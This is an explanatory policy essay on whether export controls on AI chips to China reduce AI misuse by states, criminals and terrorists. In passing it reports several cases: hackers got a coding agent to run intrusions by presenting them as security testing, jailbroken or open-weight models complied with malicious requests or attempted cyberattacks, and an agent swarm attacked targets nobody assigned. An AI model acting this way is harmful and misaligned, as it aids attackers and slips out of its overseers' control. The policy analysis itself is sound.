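# Does keeping rival countries behind in AI reduce misuse by bad actors?

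## What does it mean to keep a rival behind in AI?

Keeping a rival country behind in artificial intelligence (AI) means preserving a gap between the best AI models its developers can make and the best that one's own can make. In practice the phrase mostly describes United States policy towards China. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale to Chinese buyers of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Much of the motive is military and economic competition, but part of it is fear of misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm, mainly through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Misuse needs separate treatment because many of the people who might misuse AI have no tie to the Chinese state, and a policy against one country may or may not reach them.

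### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it through further training. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date, so a frontier model of early 2025 is an ordinary one by late 2026.

Some developers keep their models' weights private. These closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on servers that the developer or its partners control, and users send them requests over the internet. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. American firms such as Meta pioneered open-weight releases, but Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba now lead in them, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity*, a study of how far countries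 depend on foreign AI.

Whether a model is open or closed matters for misuse because it determines who controls the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. With closed models, they also filter requests and answers, monitor for suspicious accounts and can ban users. These safeguards run on the developer's side, so users can try to get around them but cannot switch them off. The filters, monitoring and bans don't apply to a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. The copy keeps its refusal training, but further training can undo it without the developer seeing. The developer also cannot recall the copies if a danger is discovered later. By contrast, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced closed models worldwide at short notice in June 2026, after a US export directive.

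In practice, an open-weight model may have few effective safeguards to remove. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when British and American government testers assessed Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Closed models also fail, as an example below shows, but a developer that hosts its own model can notice a failure and act on it.

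### Denying and outpacing

The lead is how many months or years the rival country's best AI model is behind the leading country's best. The leading country can lengthen it through technology denial, which means stopping the rival from obtaining chips, equipment, models or know-how. It can also advance faster itself by spending more on research and data centres.

Countries trying to keep rivals behind in AI have focused on restricting computing power, or "compute", for practical reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that set compute apart from data and algorithms: outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, governments can exclude buyers from the best chips, and engineers can count the operations a chip performs. Supply is also concentrated. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 per cent of the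 world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, and the United States, Europe and Japan create 89 per cent of the value in chipmaking equipment. China has ample data, factories and engineers, so compute is one of the few inputs that Washington and its allies can ration.

Know-how is harder to keep from a rival. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, without any other access to that model.

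Denial and outpacing can produce the same lead but affect misuse differently. Suppose the leading country will reach a dangerous capability in January and its rival in July, a lead of six months. If the leader speeds up and gets there the previous October, the lead grows to nine months, but the rival still arrives in July. If the leader instead cuts off chips and delays the rival until October, the lead is also nine months, but the rival gets the capability three months later. Many misusers need only a fixed level of capability, such as enough to help a novice do a particular harm, so the date they can get it matters most to them. Outpacing doesn't change that date, though it may give defenders more time with the better model first.

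### US chip controls since 2022

The controls of October 2022, which the Commerce Department tightened a year later, set performance thresholds for chips. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip above those thresholds, and officials reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, so a licence was unlikely, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. The restrictions also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the Dutch company ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Policy has since gone back and forth. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The Trump administration had also halted AI chip exports to China in April, but in July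 it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit within US export limits, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

A larger relaxation in January 2026 covered the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, considers exports of the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule covers chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers. Exports may not delay American orders, a US laboratory must test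 the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. More powerful chips stayed under the presumption of denial. This is partly a policy of outpacing, because China gets good chips but not the best, and fewer of them than American firms get. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, argued in a bureau statement that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

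The opening for licensed sales may already have closed again. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive said so in November without giving a reason. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule, in effect since 19 November, that targets a different route, renting chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 570 chips at the ceiling of the January rule. The November rule also requires licences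 for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights.

CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) connects the November rule with growing concern about hacking and bioweapon design. The passage it quotes from the rule concerns only companies from embargoed countries using American chips to train advanced models, so any effect on hackers or terrorists would have to come from limiting that training. How much the controls slow Chinese training is also open to dispute. The American Action Forum points to smuggling, the use of subsidiaries and intermediaries, and China's success in building capable models with limited compute. It advises policymakers to expect the same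 result as from the US-led Cold War export controls on the Soviet bloc, which delayed adversaries' acquisition of technology but did not prevent it.

### Four kinds of misuser

The controls are best suited to limiting misuse by the rival state itself. Its military and intelligence services can use domestic developers' best models, including any that are never released. If a shortage of chips makes those models worse, the state has worse tools, at least until it steals better ones or finds a way to use foreign models covertly.

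State-backed groups are a less clear case, because they may get help from their sponsor but can also use tools from elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it linked with high confidence to Chinese state sponsorship, had used its coding agent to target roughly thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing. It then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded. The best-known AI-run espionage campaign with a Chinese sponsor therefore used a closed American model. A weaker Chinese AI industry would not have prevented it, and if anything would have made the American tool more attractive. Anthropic did detect the campaign,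 but it could hardly have done so if the hackers had been running a private copy of the model.

Organised criminals, such as ransomware and fraud gangs, have no reason to care where a model comes from. They can pay for a closed model and try to get past its safeguards with deceptive prompts, or download an open-weight one.

Terrorists and lone individuals have the same options but usually less money and skill. For them, the important measure is uplift, which is how much a model adds to what they could already do with search engines, textbooks and other tools. Even when a model's weights are free, the cost of running it can be an obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory can hold, so a lone user would have to rent servers, use a company's hosted version,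 or use a smaller model.

Only the rival state, then, depends heavily on the rival's technology. Criminals and terrorists do not train frontier models. They use models that others have trained, and running a model for a single operation takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Ansari's assessment of hardware controls similarly treats commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states as separate kinds of adversary. Restrictions on China's chip supply can affect a criminal in Europe or a terrorist cell in Asia only by changing which models they can access.

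### The lead and the open-weight lag

What bad actors can get depends on a different gap, the open-weight lag. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the lag is the time by which the best one, from any country, trails the best closed model. The lead compares only two countries, so a government could lengthen it without changing the open-weight lag.

In late 2026, the best Chinese models and the best models anyone can download are both months behind the frontier. The two lags are similar because the best open-weight models are Chinese and their makers publish them quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the full weights for 27 July at the latest, so the public would wait no more than eleven days for them. On a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. As long as Chinese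 companies make the best open-weight models and withhold little, slowing them down also slows improvement in the models everyone else can download.

A little arithmetic makes the condition plain. Let *L* be the lead in months, *s* the time for which the rival's developers hold back their best model before publishing its weights, and *a* the lag of the best open-weight model from anyone else, including companies in the leading country. If the leading country has the best closed model and the lead stays steady, then

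open-weight lag = the smaller of (*L* + *s*) and *a*.

In a hypothetical case, the lead over China is four months, Chinese developers release the weights of their best models without holding any back, and the best non-Chinese open-weight model is seven months behind the frontier. The open-weight lag is then four months. If chip controls extend the lead to six months, the lag also grows to six. If they extend the lead to ten months, the lag grows only to seven, because would-be misusers can switch to the non-Chinese model, so the last three months of the lead don't delay them.

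Companies can change the open-weight lag without changing the lead. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag in this example would grow from four months to seven, while China would still be four months behind. If an American company published the weights of the best model, the lag would fall to zero, however far behind China was. American companies face commercial pressure to move in that direction. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Releasing better American open-weight models might win back customers, but it would also give a more capable model to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

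## How is holding a rival back supposed to reduce misuse?

Advocates of chip controls on China argue that the controls reduce misuse in four ways. A rival short of chips may release weaker open-weight models, or release them later. Fewer developers may work outside the leading country's safeguards and laws. The rival's hackers and weapons programmes may have worse tools. Developers in the leading country may also slow down and test their models for longer, because they are less afraid that a rival will overtake them.

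All four chains appear in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, alongside arguments about repression and military power. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of the Chinese critics quoted in Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), points out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. This is a good reason to check what each chain assumes and whom it would affect, though it doesn't refute the arguments.

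### Weaker downloads, or later ones

This chain matters most for criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, because they use whatever models they can get. It starts with the link between computing power and capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. A developer with fewer chips should therefore have a weaker model at any given date, and so should anyone who waits to download its weights. Anthropic is concerned that states and non-state actors could remove the safeguards from downloaded models and use them for cyberattacks or for work on biological and chemical weapons.

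The delay could be long. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on product plans, that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic argues that with tighter controls, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead, so China would not match a major 2028 model until 2029 or 2030. Someone who relies on downloaded models would wait at least as long, unless a developer outside China published an equally good one first.

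Holding a rival back also requires that the controls actually leave it short of compute. Anthropic concedes that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. November's rule on remote access targets this kind of arrangement. Anthropic wants the government to close these routes, and expects that restricting access to chips would also limit distillation, which itself requires a minimum amount of compute.

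It is less clear how a chip shortage affects whether companies publish their models. Companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models, so a company with too few to meet worldwide demand has a reason to publish its weights and let others run the model. A shortage could therefore make models weaker but easier to get. Anthropic sees Chinese developers starting to keep their best models private, but two months after Anthropic's paper came out, Moonshot announced plans to publish Kimi K3. If most Chinese developers do stop publishing, downloaders will lose access for a reason that may have nothing to do with chips. Weakening the private models would then do little more to limit what people can download.

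### Fewer developers out of reach

A private model can still be poorly guarded against misuse. A criminal whom Anthropic has banned can try to open an account with a Chinese service instead. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. Holding rivals back is meant to limit the number of developers with dangerously capable models, because when there are many, a determined misuser can look for the least careful one.

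The same reasoning applies to law. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and the ability to automate AI research. The government could block the release of any model that failed. Such a law in America could do little about a developer in China that ignored it, but chip controls might at least keep that developer's models less capable.

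This argument assumes that developers outside American jurisdiction are less careful and will stay so. Anthropic's evidence supports the claim that they are less careful now. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round refusal training. The model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American comparison models.

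Those percentages measure how readily a model answers, not whether its answers would help anyone do harm. A weak model that complies may be less dangerous than a strong one that usually refuses. R1-0528 is also old by now. The gap could close without any change in chip supply if Chinese regulators demanded better testing or the companies chose to do it. American jurisdiction alone doesn't guarantee much either, since in November 2026 Amodei was still only proposing a federal law on testing and auditing.

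### Worse tools for the rival state

The most direct argument is that restricting China's access to chips would limit the Chinese state's own capabilities. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, for drone swarms and offensive cyber work, and Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new capability within weeks.

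In a June essay, Amodei bases the case for chip controls on this kind of state power. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and argues that democracies should therefore share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. To deal with terrorists, the essay instead proposes testing before release and closer cooperation between police and intelligence agencies to catch people who try to build biological weapons with AI.

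Other advocates do not separate the two. In written testimony to a US House committee, Beall (2025) warned that superintelligent systems "in the wrong hands or without guardrails" could destroy electrical grids, develop incurable viruses and empty every bank account in the world. The first remedy Beall proposes is to protect American technology, which, according to Beall, Chinese military researchers freely buy, steal, download and turn into weapons. An extremist or a criminal gang might want to do any of these things, but better protection from Chinese military researchers would not stop them.

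This argument assumes that the Chinese state depends on Chinese models. That is plausible for secret work, because an intelligence agency would rather not send its plans to an American company's servers. But the state also has trained hackers, scientists and laboratories, so a model probably helps it less than it helps a novice. Holding China back would limit state-backed groups only as far as they rely on their sponsor's tools, and the hackers who used Claude in 2025 did not. It would have almost no effect on terrorists unless a government gave them its models.

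### Room to slow down

Anthropic argues that when a rival is close behind, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) treats the lead roughly as a limited amount of time to use, and proposes slowing the improvement of AI in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states.

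Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, or those projects could pull ahead, according to Bauschard's (2026) critical reply, *The Race to What?*. Chip controls protect that lead, so in his September essay he asks Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, as Stan reports. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". In November Amodei again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he backs three export-control bills, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

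Amodei wants an extra year or two less to prevent misuse than to let researchers make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI is increasingly able to build its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He also lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism as risks, but they did not prompt the essay. In its passage on China, as Bauschard quotes it, he warns of neglected alignment risks and of military domination, for example with AI-driven drones.

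Any reduction in misuse by criminals or terrorists would therefore be a by-product. It could happen if developers used some of the time for stronger safeguards or staged releases, such as the limited release of Mythos Preview. These measures would affect anyone who misuses American closed models, including Chinese state hackers, but not people who download a Chinese model.

Developers would also have to use the lead to be more cautious, and a chip embargo doesn't require them to. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, and Amodei blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. A longer lead over China doesn't change the competition among American companies, which is why his plan needs agreements or laws at home. Extra testing before release also shortens the lead. If American companies are six months ahead and use four of those months for testing, a Chinese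 developer matches the new model two months after its release instead of six. The American model is safer, but defenders have less time with it before China has an equivalent.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States is already far enough ahead to slow down. Its lead in research is only a few months, but it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research doesn't divide neatly into parallel tasks. American developers could match China's pace with part of their chips and use the rest for safety and security.

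This gives Washington a reason to preserve its advantage in chips. It also weakens the claim that developers need a longer lead before they can be careful. Amodei seems to agree, since the November essay, by Mowshowitz's account, says the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Parrack adds that a lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights or distil the models, so some of the time gained would have to go into securing American laboratories. Bauschard worries that an overwhelming lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to deter.

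US officials have also claimed that the lead gives them bargaining power. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments discussed a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Beijing was interested in such guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This is the official statement that most directly connects the lead with terrorists and criminals, but it is one negotiator's reading of the other side's motives. China would have its own reasons to fear terrorists with capable AI even if the two countries were level.

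### Separate policies for terrorists and great powers

Unlike these texts, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes separate policies for terrorists and rival powers. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. For great powers, they propose deterrence. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage its project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking its data centres. For "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, they propose nonproliferation. Threats can restrain a superpower's intentions, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists are able to do.

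They would do this by tracking chips, stopping smugglers, protecting model weights, and having developers screen their users and block malicious requests.

How far China trails the United States is only indirectly relevant to keeping dangerous models from terrorists. Terrorists would have access to less if China drew level and both countries guarded their most dangerous weights than if China trailed by two years and published everything. Hendrycks and colleagues advise superpowers against trying to be the only state with capable AI. They worry about a rival superpower stealing weights, but they think the public release of a model that could help to make weapons of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat", because nobody can reverse it and terrorists are far more likely than states to build bioweapons. They also want an international agreement never to publish the weights of a model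 with an expert virologist's abilities. Such an agreement would achieve little without China, so chip controls could make it harder to keep dangerous models from terrorists if they made Beijing less willing to sign.

The separation is less clear for chips. The paper's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and sends them on to China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a small pariah state. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that because compute determines capability, export controls "substantially limit the capabilities of rogue actors". But terrorists don't train their own models, so the controls limit them mainly by holding back whoever does the training. For terrorists, even this argument for chip controls therefore depends on what Chinese developers publish.

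### Chips and uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Amodei has gone further, comparing AI chips for China to nuclear weapons for North Korea, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*, an account of the 2026 Davos meeting. His June essay is more careful. It compares today's AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and suggests that the most powerful future systems may be more like weaponizable nuclear material.

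Like uranium, chips are physical goods that take elaborate industrial processes to produce, and few suppliers can make the best chips. Quantity matters for both, because more fissile material can mean a larger explosion and more compute usually means a more capable model. Officials can license sales of both, count stocks and inspect sites. Unlike with uranium, manufacturers can also build controls into chips. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a chip could measure signal delays from several landmarks to establish its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it had left the permitted country.

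The comparison between chips and uranium weakens once the chips have trained a model. Every uranium bomb needs its own uranium, so whoever holds the uranium controls the number of bombs. Chips produce model weights, which anyone who has them can copy almost for free. Confiscating every chip that trained Kimi K3 would not remove any downloaded copies. Hendrycks and colleagues compare weights to a published bioweapon "cookbook". That fits fairly well for biology, because the user still needs materials and laboratory skill. For hacking, the weights are closer to a finished weapon, since the model can carry out much of the attack itself.

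Chinese companies have used chips in South-East Asia over the internet, which no company can do with another country's uranium. Physics also sets how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as developers find better methods. Anthropic argues that finding those methods takes compute too, so a developer short of chips will find fewer methods. A chip shortage would then slow a rival's own discoveries, but it would do much less to keep the rival from using methods that others have published.

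The nuclear precedent also supports a different policy from the one Amodei's comparison suggests. America's monopoly on the bomb ended with the first Soviet test in 1949. The nonproliferation regime that followed left both superpowers armed while they worked to keep the weapon from others. China already makes models close to the frontier, so its position is closer to the Soviet Union's than to North Korea's. After the Soviet collapse, the American Nunn–Lugar programme helped contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia, because loose material there endangered everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that Washington should urge China to safeguard its own chips. For preventing misuse by terrorists, it is more urgent to safeguard China's model weights, which Washington cannot control by withholding export licences.

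## Why might misuse grow whatever the size of the lead?

Critics of holding China back argue that criminals and terrorists need only a model that is good enough for their purposes. Once the models anyone can download are that good, they stay that good, and later ones are better. On this view, a bigger lead delays misuse, which is the benefit most arguments for holding China back rely on, but does much less to limit how bad it gets.

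### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The best-known version of this argument comes from Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that more advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the conclusion that stopping such models from spreading is the only remedy.

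Toner's reason is that training the best model in the world costs more every year, while matching any given level of performance costs less. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Policies can therefore aim at two kinds of target. A frontier target concerns whatever the most advanced systems can do at the moment, and governments can pursue it by watching a few enormous projects. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. To keep that ability from spreading, governments would have to watch more and smaller projects every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to suspect anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary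 soil contains a little uranium.

Her essay argues against the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep AI from terrorists, but she doesn't object to chip controls in general. She considers them useless for stopping someone with eight GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI models) in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Keeping China behind is a frontier target in her sense, while misuse by criminals and terrorists depends on fixed capabilities. The policy could therefore work as designed and still leave most of the misuse problem in place.

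When Toner presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two before new capabilities become openly available. She also favours such a delay, so their remaining disagreement is about how much it would help.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the mechanism formally. A developer spends *i* dollars on training. Hardware converts the money into a number of computing operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms convert those operations into a model with performance *p*:

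*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Over time, a dollar buys more computing power, and the same computing power produces a more capable model. The computing power per dollar of GPUs used in machine learning has doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

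Each improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Each improvement also buys a better model for the same money, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Developers with the most money benefit from the performance effect, so they can stay ahead while everyone else reaches their earlier level.

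The paper gives an example with three developers: a very large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. At first, none of them can afford a model that has some "Capability X". After one round of improvements the large investor can, after a second the mid-sized company can, and after a third the individual can. By then the large investor is far beyond X, so it still has an advantage even though all three can afford a model with X.

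This simple version assumes that developers each spend a constant amount, benefit equally from new methods, and use only models they have trained themselves. In reality, the leaders' spending has grown much faster, and total investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. The leaders have also become secretive. OpenAI published GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Both trends widen the gap between leaders and followers.

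Published weights let an individual use Capability X without waiting for training to become affordable. Criminals and terrorists therefore get X once a developer that can afford to train it publishes the weights, and cheaper training increases the number of developers who can do this.

### What a longer lag changes

Let *F*(*t*) be the capability of the leading country's best model at date *t*, and suppose open-weight models trail it by *L* months. The best model anyone can download then has capability *F*(*t* − *L*). This *L* equals the leading country's lead over its rival if the rival makes the best open-weight models and releases them immediately.

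Now let *D* be the level at which some particular harm becomes practical. If the leader passes *D* at date *T*, open-weight models pass it at *T* + *L*. After that, their margin above the dangerous level is

*F*(*t* − *L*) − *D*.

A longer lag delays the date when the margin starts to grow. The margin's growth rate after that depends on *F*, the leader's own progress, because open-weight models repeat that progress *L* months later.

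Suppose the leader passes the dangerous level in January 2027 and capability then grows by the same amount every month. Open-weight models pass that level in May 2027 if they lag by four months, or in September 2027 if they lag by eight. By January 2029, they are 20 months of progress beyond it with the shorter lag and 16 months with the longer one.

One rough measure of misuse potential is the accumulated excess, which adds up how far open-weight models are above the level in each month since they passed it. If that margin grows steadily, the total rises with the square of the time elapsed. After two years, open-weight models have been above the level for 20 months if the lag is four months, and for 16 months if it is eight. Doubling the lag therefore cuts the total by 36 per cent, from 400 (20 squared) to 256 (16 squared). After four years, the cut is only 17 per cent.

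| Time since the leader passed the level | Open models' margin with a 4-month lag | Open models' margin with an 8-month lag | Reduction in accumulated excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 months' progress | 4 months' progress | 75% |
| 24 months | 20 months' progress | 16 months' progress | 36% |
| 48 months | 44 months' progress | 40 months' progress | 17% |

The longer lag leaves open-weight models four months' progress weaker at every date than they would otherwise have been. The amount of excess misuse it prevents keeps rising, but falls as a share of the total because the total rises faster.

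Adding up the margin also assumes that harm increases with capability. Some harms may instead depend only on whether a model can get a novice past the hard step. For those harms, the number of months the capability is available is a better measure. The longer lag removes four of the 20 months up to January 2029, or four of the 44 up to January 2031.

Steady growth describes the recent past fairly well, at least on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single measure of capability. On that measure, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In the best fit to the data, however, the pace increased from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. In the formula, any such speed-up also reaches open-weight models, after the usual lag.

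The choice of scale matters a good deal, though. Ho and colleagues also found that their measure predicts the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies that length by about 7.6. If misuse potential is proportional to task length, it grows exponentially, and four extra months of lag roughly halve it at any date. With the same dates as before, the longer lag reduces the accumulated excess by 55 per cent after two years and by 49 per cent after four. But the total with the eight-month lag is more than 70 times as large after four years as after two. Under this assumption, a longer lag helps more than in the straight-line example, but misuse potential also grows far more.

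### The cost of running a model

A model that passes the dangerous level is of little use to attackers who can't afford to use it, but that obstacle is shrinking quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

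The cost of matching a score falls fastest at the beginning, at a rate of about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors arrive. If so, some of the early drop is a shrinking profit margin, and the underlying cost falls less steeply.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that quality-adjusted prices fall by 71 per cent a year, or between three- and fourfold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a fall of only about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and none in the last six months of that period. Much of the disagreement is about what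 to measure. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale.

Epoch AI's method comes closer to an attacker's situation, because an attacker can choose the cheapest model that works. But an attack is more like a long job with many steps and failed attempts than an exam question, and Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen. Zhu's task data can't refute Epoch AI's estimate either, because they omit most of the models behind it. Thirteenfold probably overstates the fall in the cost of a complete attack, but no one has measured by how much.

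Some offensive hacking is already cheap in absolute terms. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

These savings come from switching to newer models. Zhu finds that the list price of a model that stays on sale falls by only about 7 per cent a year. If developers stopped publishing weights, the cost of running the models already in circulation would still fall as chips and software improved, but probably at a much lower rate than the headline figures.

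### The cost of training one

Training a model costs much more than running it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. Training costs affect criminals indirectly, by determining how many developers could make a dangerous model that criminals might then download, buy access to or steal.

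Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Their range is from no improvement to 50-fold, mainly because they had to infer the value of extra computation from just three families of Meta's Llama models.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much less computation later developers need each year to match a score that one developer has already reached. This is closer to the question that matters for misuse. Later developers have an advantage because they know the goal is achievable and can train on the first developer's outputs. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the median fall in computation was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. A critic objected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had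 inflated the results. Without them the average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold. It is harder to dismiss the objections that later developers may train their models to do well on the tests and that reasoning models shift some computation from training to running. The author forecasts a 20-fold fall each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between two and 200.

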